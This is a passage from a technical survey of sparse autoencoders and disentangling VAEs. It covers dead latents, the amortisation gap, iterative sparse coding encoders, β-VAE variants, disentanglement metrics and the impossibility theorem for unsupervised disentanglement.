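‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is usually 1/32. A dead latent can therefore learn to represent something the live latents miss, and return to normal use once its activation is large enough to enter the top k.

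Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with an initialization that makes each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column. This probably helps because a latent reduces the error only if its column points partly in the direction of what the reconstruction is missing. If the row and column start as unrelated random directions, a latent that fires is about as likely to add error as to remove it, and training suppresses many such latents. A latent whose row and column are parallel fires on inputs that contain its column's direction.

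Without either remedy, up to 90% of the latents died in an SAE with two million latents on GPT-2 Small. With both, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. The language models and dictionary sizes differ, so comparing these figures does not measure the remedies' effect exactly. In the GPT-2 Small experiments, though, the number of dead latents generally fell during training with either remedy, after an early spike.

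AuxK can still be slow to revive latents when k is small. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) used it for SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, with k from 16 to 256 and from 2,048 to 16,384 latents. The sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their latents, especially when the dictionary was large, and some never brought all of them into use. Makhzani and Frey's schedule addresses the same problem by delaying the small k until the latents have had time to learn.

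### Latents that are dead before training

SAEs trained on some networks have many dead latents even with AuxK. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of SAE on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the protein model ESM3, 20% to 80% died, depending on the layer.

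They traced much of the difference to activation outliers, which are dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same for every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of 0.01 on the large dimension receives about +10 from it and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 receives about −10 and never fires.

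More generally, if μ is the average activation vector and w a latent's encoder row, the encoder's initial output is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is a constant shift, and only w·(x − μ) depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measured their relative size with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. A large γ causes two kinds of dead latents, which they call dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK. Dead-by-ReLU latents have such a negative shift that they never get above zero. Dead-by-TopK latents are positive but never among the k largest, because other latents have larger shifts.

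For random starting weights, the shifts and the input-dependent terms are both approximately Gaussian across latents, and their standard deviations have the ratio γ. In 100,000 inputs, the largest input-dependent term is about C = 4.26 standard deviations above its average. A latent is therefore dead-by-ReLU if its shift is more negative than that, which has probability

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is about 1 in 100,000 at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. For TopK selection the bar is higher, and the share of latents that never win is approximately

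Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m)

for m latents. With k = 64 and m = 8,192, t is about 2.42. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold 3, the formula gives 98%, and Simon and colleagues measured 98% before training. At γ = 8, roughly the value for the ESM3 layer they studied most, it gives 97%, but the measured share was 83%. Part of such a gap can come from activations with heavier tails than a Gaussian, because an occasional extreme input can make a latent fire when the formula counts it as dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ still ranked the death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK.

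Training revives the two kinds of dead latents at very different speeds. In experiments on synthetic data with γ = 20, dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant latents shrank and made room for them. Dead-by-ReLU latents stayed dead until the offset b, which the SAE subtracts from each input, approached μ. When the researchers froze b, these latents never revived. At γ of 30 or more, b had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance to μ after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead.

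AuxK does little to reduce this delay. It applies ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative outputs receive no gradient. It mainly keeps latents from dropping below zero while the dominant ones shrink, which helps at moderate γ but not when most latents start below zero.

A much simpler remedy is to start b at the centre of the activations, which removes the shift before training begins. This mean-centring adds no computation when the SAE runs.

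| Activations | When counted | Remedy | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | before training | none | 98% |
| AlphaFold 3 | before training | mean-centring | under 5% |
| ESM3 | before training | none | 83% |
| ESM3 | before training | mean-centring | near zero |
| ESM3 | end of training | none | about 75% |
| ESM3 | end of training | AuxK | about 25% |
| ESM3 | end of training | mean-centring | near zero |

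The genome model Evo1 was an exception. Even after centring, 73% of the latents were dead before training and about 58% afterwards. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations held 99% of the variance, so latents aligned with those four directions were always selected over the others. Rescaling the components to equal variance eliminated these dead latents.

Outliers do not explain every dead latent in language models. Gao and colleagues initialised b at the geometric median of their data, a kind of centre, and still lost up to 90% of their latents without other remedies. Their dictionary also had more than 200 times as many latents as the 8,192 that Simon and colleagues normally used. High learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill latents that start alive.

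### Alive but meaningless

Keeping a latent active does not guarantee that it represents anything. This is clearest with equal quotas. If a feature occurs on 0.1% of inputs and each latent must fire on 1%, even a perfect detector has to fire on nine inputs without the feature for each one that has it. Makhzani and Frey found that very small quotas also caused problems, producing features too rare and varied to divide images into useful parts. AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the model's remaining error, some of which may be noise.

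Large dictionaries have contained many latents that fired but seemed useless. In Bricken and colleagues' widest SAEs, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious interpretation. Nanda's replication had no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had nearly identical encoder rows but decoder columns that looked random, and a single input activated 95% of them.

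In the February update, Anthropic's researchers suggested that these latents had never learned a useful decoder direction, so training reduced their weights whenever they fired, until they responded to almost nothing. They attributed this to the L1 penalty, not to any attempt to force latents into use. The cluster shows that a low death rate can hide wasted capacity, but it is only indirect evidence against quotas or AuxK.

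Simon and colleagues' results on ESM3 show that the method used to keep latents alive affects which concepts an SAE captures. They counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent detected accurately. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. Normalising each activation vector instead of centring it also cut the share of dead latents, to about 20%, but that SAE captured fewer concepts than the untreated one. Mean-centring lets latents respond to the content of the input without requiring any of them to fire, so its success does not show that forcing latents to fire would work as well.

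## How well the encoder finds the best sparse code

An SAE with a good dictionary and no dead latents can still give an input a poor code, because its encoder predicts the code in one pass (amortised inference) instead of searching for the best one. The amortisation gap is the difference between the predicted code and the best sparse code.

### Solving for the code

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) takes a fixed dictionary D and looks for the code that minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. It starts from z = 0 and repeats two operations. The first is a gradient step, which changes the code in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

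u = z + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dz)

Here L is any number above the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the step from overshooting. The second operation is a soft threshold, which moves each entry of u towards zero by λ/2L and stops at zero. If latents cannot be negative, this is

z = ReLU(u − λ/2L)

The gradient step depends on x − Dz, the part of the input the current code does not reconstruct. Suppose two unit columns d₁ and d₂ have an inner product of 0.9, the input is exactly d₁, λ is 0.2 and L is 2. The first step gives the code (0.45, 0.40), because d₂'s inner product with the input is almost as large as d₁'s. As the first latent accounts for more of the input, the second shrinks, and it reaches zero on the 44th step. The code settles at (0.9, 0), which is the best one under this penalty. Researchers call this competition between latents "explaining away".

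A one-layer SAE encoder has the same form as the first step of ISTA. Starting from z = 0, that step gives ReLU(Dᵀx/L − λ/2L), which is a linear map followed by a negative bias and a ReLU. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (Denil, 2012) used this argument to explain why some very simple features succeed in image recognition.

An SAE can improve on ISTA's first step because it learns its encoder weights. In the example, an encoder row for d₂ perpendicular to d₁ would keep the second latent at zero. The encoder rows in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs tilted away from each other in this way. But the rows cannot cancel every overlap when the dictionary has more columns than dimensions.

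### Learning a few steps

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, designed encoders that fall between one step and a full search. They wrote ISTA as

z ← h(Wx + Sz), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L

where h is the soft threshold and S contains the inhibition between latents. Repeating this a fixed number of times gives a network whose layers share the same weights. Learned ISTA (LISTA) keeps that structure but learns W, S and the thresholds. For each training input, a slower algorithm first finds the optimal code, and training then reduces the squared difference between LISTA's output and that code. LISTA can beat ISTA at the same number of steps because it only has to work on inputs like the training data.

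Gregor and LeCun tested this on image patches of 10 × 10 pixels. FISTA in the table is a faster version of ISTA.

| Encoder | Error in the code, 100 latents | Error in the code, 400 latents |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with tanh | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One layer with soft threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

To match one step of LISTA, FISTA needed 18 steps with 100 latents and 35 with 400. The benefit for classification was much smaller. On MNIST, the error was 2.65% for a related encoder that updates one latent at a time, 2.32% for the same encoder with ten extra steps, and 2.15% for the optimal codes.

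LISTA needs a finished dictionary. Predictive sparse decomposition, which Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2010) described in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trains the encoder and dictionary together. With f(x) for the encoder's output, the loss is

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + ‖z − f(x)‖²

The training loop in LeCun's (2010) lecture slides alternates between optimizing the codes and optimizing the weights, as does the earlier method of Ranzato and colleagues. Each search for a code starts at f(x).

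An SAE uses its encoder's output as the code instead of searching for the best one. The reconstruction error trains both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder is therefore never trained to match a better code, and the decoder's dictionary adapts to the codes that the encoder can produce.

### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Sparse coding had outperformed simpler methods in image recognition, but it was unclear whether the credit belonged to its dictionaries or its codes. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested the two separately. They learned dictionaries of 1,600 columns from small patches of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. They then paired each dictionary with several encoders and trained a linear classifier on the results. These are some of the accuracies in cross-validation:

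| Source of the dictionary | Its usual encoder | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random image patches | 76.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Vector quantisation | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Sparse coding | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Vector quantisation, which describes each patch with a single column, was 6.5 percentage points behind sparse coding when each method used its own encoder. The difference disappeared when both used the same encoder. Even columns copied from random patches were nearly as good as learned ones.

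One pass with a soft threshold matched the full search here, but did worse when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labelled images per category, a dictionary learned by sparse coding gave 72.6% accuracy with the full search and 67.7% with a fixed threshold. Adjusting the threshold so that each input's code had exactly 20 non-zero entries, much as a k-sparse autoencoder does, raised accuracy from 67.7% to 70.1%.

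The finding that the dictionary hardly matters for classification does not apply to interpretability. A classifier only needs latents that are informative together, whereas SAE researchers interpret the dictionary's columns one by one, and they would learn nothing about what a network has learned from columns that were random patches. Classification accuracy is also a weak test of the code itself, because in Denil's experiments it was surprisingly unrelated to how close a code was to the optimum.

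### The amortisation gap

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by ReLU cannot recover every sparse code. The theorem assumes that there are more latents than dimensions (m > d) and that any two latents can be active together. It holds even when an ideal algorithm could recover every code from the same dictionary.

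Let z be a non-negative code with x = Dz. The encoder's output before ReLU is then Mz, where M = WD is an m × m matrix.

1. If only latent i is active, in amount 1, its output is Mᵢᵢ, which must be 1.
2. If latents i and j are both active in amount 1, the output for i is Mᵢᵢ + Mᵢⱼ. This must also be 1, so Mᵢⱼ is zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so M is the identity matrix, which has rank m.
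4. But M maps codes through a space of d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, which is a contradiction.

A bias does not help if the latents vary in size, because it adds the same amount to large and small values.

When the three colour directions lay in a plane, an encoder that took dot products and applied a ReLU halved the values for red and green if both were present. Other encoder weights could correct that mixture, but no single set of weights could recover every primary on its own and every pair.

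The argument also covers TopK and JumpReLU, which pass on the values of active latents unchanged. But it concerns exact values, and in the red and green example the encoder finds the right two latents. Least squares could then correct their sizes. The theorem is also a worst-case result. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer encoders found the active latents with high probability, given random codes and weights that started close to the true dictionary.

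Their experiments measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 latents, 8 dimensions and 3 active latents per input. Each encoder's score was the correlation between true and predicted latents. When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. MLPs of different widths overtook the SAE after roughly the same total computation. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 latents, 200 dimensions and 20 active latents.

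When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding predicted the latents over 10% better than the others. By the researchers' count, it used about as much computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units. Sparse coding and the MLPs also learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's dictionary was.

To test encoders on real activations, O'Neill and colleagues trained three, each with 16,896 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. One was the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative method related to ISTA, which ran for 100 steps per batch. One copy of GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 latents from each method, and another used each explanation to predict which examples would activate that latent.

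| Encoder | Normalised error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed the activations better with fewer active latents, and its latents were easier to explain. Its encoder had about 149 million weights, compared with 13 million for the single layer. LCA used about half as many active latents and had not been optimised for this scale, so its result is not a fair test of iterative inference. The only SAE baseline was an L1-trained ReLU SAE, so the size of the gap for TopK and JumpReLU is unknown.

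The computation required is the main obstacle to searching for codes at scale. For a trained SAE, each optimisation step takes about as much computation as a full pass through the autoencoder. Klindt and colleagues leave open which sparse coding algorithms could handle tens of millions of latents.

### Which concepts each encoder can isolate

The encoder's non-linearity also limits the regions of input space in which a latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the common non-linearities as projections, which replace the encoder's linear output with the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries, and for TopK, only those that also have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with an on-off decision, and that decision is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

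A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. For example, if three concepts lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, any ReLU latent that is active at 1 is also active at 0 or 3. Whether a TopK latent is active depends on how its output compares with those of the other latents, so its active region can have a more flexible shape, roughly a set of pyramids that meet at the origin. This suits concepts that differ in direction, but a fixed k allots every concept the same number of latents, even if some need more than others.

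Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits with two artificial datasets. The first had clusters of points in a plane, some of them too close to the origin for a straight line to separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 1 (the maximum) on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK had difficulty with both kinds of cluster. The second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions along which the cluster varied, while the other SAEs used more latents for clusters that varied along more dimensions.

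Their alternative, SpaDE, measures distances instead of taking dot products:

zᵢ = sparsemaxᵢ(−γ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Each wᵢ is a prototype, a point in the input space, and γ controls sparsity. Sparsemax, the function Wang and colleagues used, again makes the latents sum to 1. With prototypes at 0, 1 and 3 and γ = 1, an input of 1 gives (0, 1, 0), so the middle latent isolates the middle concept. An input of 0.9 gives (0.1, 0.9, 0).

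SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster and on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On activations from the image model DINOv2, they scored 1 for four of ten image classes. These tests favour SpaDE because clusters, parts of speech and image classes are mutually exclusive concepts, which suit a method based on the nearest prototype. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this focus. The results give little evidence about the case that motivated SAEs, in which an activation is the sum of many features present at once.

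### Choosing latents one after another

Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, brought back sequential inference with the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE). Its encoder starts with the whole input as the residual r and repeats three operations:

1. Find the column dⱼ with the largest dot product with r.
2. Add that dot product to latent j.
3. Subtract the same amount of dⱼ from r.

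For the two columns with an inner product of 0.9, matching pursuit finds the right latent at once and leaves no residual. But it never undoes a choice. With the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, so two latents can reconstruct it perfectly. Matching pursuit instead starts with 1.4 of the third column, because that dot product is the largest, then adds 0.16 of the first, which leaves an error of 0.12.

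Each step of MP-SAE leaves the residual perpendicular to the column just chosen, so the next choice tends to describe something different. Costa and colleagues expected this to help with hierarchies, in which a specific feature appears only with a more general one. They generated data from 20 directions, with parents perpendicular to their children and adjustable overlap between siblings. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the parent's direction into the child's column, a form of absorption. MP-SAE recovered both levels when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, but at 0.9 it recovered the hierarchy but not the similarity between siblings.

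A weak encoder cannot explain all of this difference. At a correlation of 0, all 20 directions were perpendicular, so a single ReLU layer could have computed the true code exactly. The ordinary SAEs learned the wrong columns because their losses allowed it. MP-SAE also used a different stopping rule, continuing until the residual was small instead of targeting a set number of active latents.

On four image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity. Its dictionary columns overlapped more overall, but the ones it selected together overlapped less. Additional steps never increased the error, so researchers can choose the number of latents after training, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when k changes. However, the steps must run in order, and each step in the basic version compares the residual with the whole dictionary. Costa and colleagues presented MP-SAE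 as a way to test assumptions about features and did not claim it was a superior design.

### Can the network read what a stronger encoder finds?

Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful encoder might recover features that the language model cannot use. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies one non-linearity, much like a latent in an SAE encoder, so it cannot run 100 steps of ISTA to find a feature.

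O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive because activations are the product of many layers of computation, and they cite the MLP's higher explanation scores. Later layers could also carry out several steps of inference together, so the worry is strongest near the network's output, where few layers remain. The linear decoder also provides some protection, since every latent must add a fixed direction that helps reconstruct the activations.

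A high explanation score does not show that the network uses a latent. O'Neill and colleagues mention an earlier study of image models in which K-means clusters scored higher on interpretability than SAE latents. A powerful encoder could likewise assign latents to groups of inputs that people recognise but the network never groups together.

The best sparse code can also differ from what the network detects. If only d₁ is present and d₂ overlaps with it by 0.9, ISTA correctly sets the second latent to zero. But a neuron that reads along d₂ still receives an input of 0.9, which may affect the network's later computation. A better code therefore describes more accurately how an activation was composed, while a one-pass encoder may be closer to what the next layer detects. One could test whether the network uses a latent by subtracting its contribution and measuring the change in the model's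 predictions, but O'Neill and colleagues compared their encoders only on explanations.

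## Disentangling autoencoders and the limits of independence

SAE training favours codes with few active latents for each input. Disentangling autoencoders instead restrict the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. They try to give each factor of variation, such as position or colour, its own latent, mainly by encouraging the latents to be statistically independent. Most are modified variational autoencoders (VAEs).

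### Codes with noise

For each input x, a VAE's encoder outputs two numbers per latent, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. Training then draws a random code from this Gaussian distribution, q(z | x):

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ

Each εⱼ comes from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. All the randomness is in ε, so gradients can pass through μ and σ to the encoder. The decoder reconstructs x from z. With a standard Gaussian prior p(z) on every latent, the loss for one input is

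(average of −log p(x | z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where the average is over random codes. If the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of variance s², the first term is the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. The second term is

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 on every input adds nothing to this term, but it carries no information. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats. The term therefore penalizes precision, and latents that barely improve reconstruction tend to become pure noise.

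Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic explain in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) that this loss is never lower than −log p(x), the quantity that maximum likelihood would minimise. The gap is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. The noise in a VAE also removes the incentive, present in sparse coding, to shrink the latents and scale up the decoder. Halving a latent and doubling the decoder's response leaves the reconstruction unchanged only if σ halves too, and halving σ adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL term. If the latent had a mean square of 1, its smaller values lower that term by only 0.375 nats.

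After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the code.

### β-VAE and the capacity schedule

β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a weight β greater than 1. With a Gaussian decoder, this has the same effect as assuming β times as much noise in the data. Suppose the decoder is linear and the data vary along perpendicular directions, with a Gaussian distribution along each. The best solution then reduces the error along each direction to βs², and drops any direction whose variance is already below that. If s² is 0.2, position has a variance of 9 and colour has a variance of 1, then β = 1 keeps both. With β = 10 the cut-off is 2, so the code keeps position and loses colour.

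Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, turned this ordering into a training schedule. They replaced the weighted KL term with

γ |KL − C|

where γ is a large constant and C is a target that rises from zero during training. While C is small, the code has room only for the factor that reduces the reconstruction error most. Other factors enter as C grows, ideally through latents that are still unused. On coloured dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, separate latents came to represent position, size, shape, rotation and colour.

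*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) gives an example with pictures of two balls of different sizes, placed independently. Misplacing the larger ball increases the reconstruction error more, so the VAE learns to encode its position first and the smaller ball's position later. In most runs, the two positions ended up in separate latents. The example depends on the unequal sizes, because independence alone would not make the VAE encode one ball before the other.

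The schedule needs tuning, and *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) criticises it as hard to control across datasets. The paper instead uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to increase the capacity automatically.

### What the KL term penalises

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, asked which part of the KL term encourages disentanglement. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which is the average of q(z | x) over all inputs, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of latent j alone. Because the prior is a product of separate terms, one can write

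ln [q(z | x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z | x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ ln [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

Everything that the right-hand side adds cancels out. Averaging over inputs and codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first term is the mutual information between input and code, or how much the code reveals about the input. The second is the total correlation, which is zero only if the latents are independent. The third measures how far each latent's own distribution is from the prior.

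Suppose the encoder gives two latents a noise variance of σ² = 0.25 on every input, and their means follow a joint Gaussian distribution with variances of 0.75 and a covariance of 0.5. With the noise included, each latent has a variance of 1, as the prior requires, and their correlation is 0.5. The average KL term is 1.386 nats, of which 1.242 is mutual information and 0.144 is total correlation. A β-VAE with β = 4 raises the penalty to 5.54 nats, and 90% of that comes from the mutual information, which the decoder needs. Multiplying only the total correlation by 4 gives a total penalty of 1.82 nats.

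Chen and colleagues therefore proposed β-TCVAE, which puts the weight β on the total correlation and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE, from the same year, has an equivalent loss. Both losses are hard to compute because q(z) depends on the entire dataset.

FactorVAE uses a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the total correlation. Shuffling each latent separately across a batch produces codes with independent latents, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from the original codes. If S is the probability it assigns to a code being original, then S/(1 − S) estimates the ratio q(z)/Πⱼ q(zⱼ). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over original codes gives an estimate of the total correlation.

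β-TCVAE needs no second network. It estimates q(z) from the current batch of M inputs, out of N in the dataset:

ln q(zᵢ) ≈ ln [(1/NM) Σⱼ q(zᵢ | xⱼ)]

A code is far more probable under the input that produced it than under almost any other, so a random batch without that input would give an estimate that is much too low. The formula always includes that input and reduces its weight to compensate, but the estimate is still biased.

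DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, uses a simpler measure. It penalises squared differences between the latents' covariance matrix and the identity matrix. Version I uses the covariance of the encoder's means, and version II uses that of the noisy codes. Covariance misses some forms of dependence. For example, a standard Gaussian latent is uncorrelated with its own square.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues compared all these methods in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) and extended the work in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). The table combines their results with those of Burgess and of Chen. MIG, explained below, is a disentanglement score.

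| Method | What it adds to the VAE loss | How training computes it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | extra weight on the whole KL term | exact formula for each input | a larger β made noisy codes less correlated but their means more so |
| Capacity schedule | distance of the KL term from a rising target | exact formula for each input | separated the factors of coloured dSprites; very sensitive to the final target |
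| FactorVAE | total correlation | discriminator and shuffled codes | similar MIG to β-TCVAE in some settings; worse than β-VAE on dSprites with fully connected layers |
| β-TCVAE | extra weight on total correlation | weighted average over the batch | highest median MIG in Chen's comparison, but many runs scored poorly |
| DIP-VAE-I | covariance of the means | covariance over the batch | means stayed nearly uncorrelated |
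| DIP-VAE-II | covariance of the noisy codes | covariance over the batch | means uncorrelated on some datasets but not on others |

The difference between means and noisy codes matters because researchers use and interpret the means. In the numerical example, the means have a correlation of 0.67 and a total correlation of 0.29 nats. The total correlation of the noisy codes is half that, because the noise hides part of the dependence. A stronger penalty can therefore lower the measured dependence partly by adding noise, while the means stay correlated.

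### Scoring disentanglement

Most disentanglement scores require data whose true factors are known. Chen and colleagues introduced one such score, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the mutual information with the most informative latent, subtracts that with the second most informative, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average of these values over all factors. It is 1 if each factor has one latent that determines it and no other latent carries any information about it.

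DCI disentanglement, by Eastwood and Williams, starts from the latents instead. A classifier predicts each factor from the code, which shows how important each latent is for each factor. Each latent's importances are scaled to sum to 1, and their entropy is computed using logarithms with the number of factors as the base. This entropy is 0 if the latent is important for only one factor and 1 if it is equally important for all of them. The score is the weighted average of 1 minus this entropy over all latents, with more weight on the important ones.

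MIG and DCI disentanglement can disagree completely. If one latent takes four values that encode two yes-or-no factors, MIG is 1 because no other latent is needed, but DCI disentanglement is 0 because the latent mixes both factors. If two latents encode the same factor identically, the MIG for that factor is 0, but each latent scores 1 on DCI disentanglement because it encodes only one factor.

Locatello and colleagues found a milder case in practice. Two models trained on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, looked about equally disentangled, but MIG and DCI ranked them in opposite orders. Their MIG scores were 0.66 and 0.33, while their DCI scores were 0.77 and 0.94. The researchers recommend combining the importances as DCI does, and ideally estimating them in more than one way. The scores were stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100.

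### Why a Gaussian prior has no preferred axes

Suppose two latents, a for position and b for colour, are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

These are also independent standard Gaussians. Each has variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The joint density depends only on a² + b², which equals u² + v². For example, the code (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0), and both have a squared length of 2.

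If the encoder applies this rotation and the decoder reverses it, the reconstructions are the same, the prior fits equally well, and the total correlation is still zero. But u and v each mix position with colour. An L1 penalty would distinguish the two codes, because it favours the sparser one.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that, for any rotationally symmetric prior, neither the probability of the data nor the ideal VAE loss changes when the encoder rotates the code and the decoder reverses the rotation. Yet VAEs often align their latents with recognisable factors.

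### Why trained models align anyway

Rolínek and colleagues explain this by a restriction on the encoder. The ideal loss allows any Gaussian distribution over codes, but a standard encoder outputs one σ per latent, so the noise in different latents is independent and its covariance matrix is diagonal. When the latents need different amounts of noise, the encoder cannot rotate that noise along with the means.

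Suppose the decoder is linear with two perpendicular columns, of length 3 for position and 1 for colour. The noise then adds an expected squared error of

9σ₁² + σ₂²

When the noise is small, the KL term depends on it almost entirely through the product σ₁²σ₂². If that product is fixed at 0.0001, the error is lowest with variances of about 0.0033 for position and 0.03 for colour, which give an error of 0.06. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have a squared length of 5, so the best choice is a variance of 0.01 for each latent, which gives an error of 0.10. The original axes are better because the encoder can use less noise for position, where noise adds more to the error, and more noise for colour.

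This preference disappears if the two columns are equally long, since rotating them then changes neither length. The mechanism therefore separates factors by their effect on the reconstruction, much as PCA does. It also explains the example of the two balls.

For non-linear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved a similar result about a simplified version of the loss. When this simplified loss is at its minimum, small changes in different latents move the output in perpendicular directions. The simplification assumes that every latent is either precise or unused, which was close to true for more than 90% of training in their experiments.

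They tested the explanation by letting the encoder output a full covariance matrix, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, a disentanglement score similar to MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to an ordinary autoencoder's 0.09. On artificial data with two factors and a linear map, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. So part of β-VAE's success comes from its diagonal covariance, which its designers probably chose for convenience.

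### The impossibility theorem

For Gaussian factors, a rotation is enough to produce an equally good but entangled code. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that something similar exists for *any* independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. The proof constructs them in four steps:

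1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate or reflect the result with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. It is still a standard Gaussian.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, to return to the original distribution.

If two uniform factors have values 0.9 and 0.5, their Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree transformation above turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which become 0.82 and 0.82 as percentiles. Changing only the first factor, from 0.9 to 0.1, changes both new coordinates from 0.82 to 0.18.

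Suppose a decoder g generates the data from z. A second decoder that first undoes f and then applies g generates the same data from f(z). A learning method uses only the data, so it cannot identify which set of factors is the real one. If its code is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z). *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, points out that even unlimited data would not help.

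Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a related result in 1999 for non-linear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures. The theorem still allows disentangling in practice, but only with assumptions about both the model and the data, beyond independence. The diagonal covariance is one such assumption, and it helps only if the real factors differ in their effect on the reconstruction. Sparse coding assumes sparse latents and a linear decoder, which together rule out most of the functions f.

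### A study of 12,000 models

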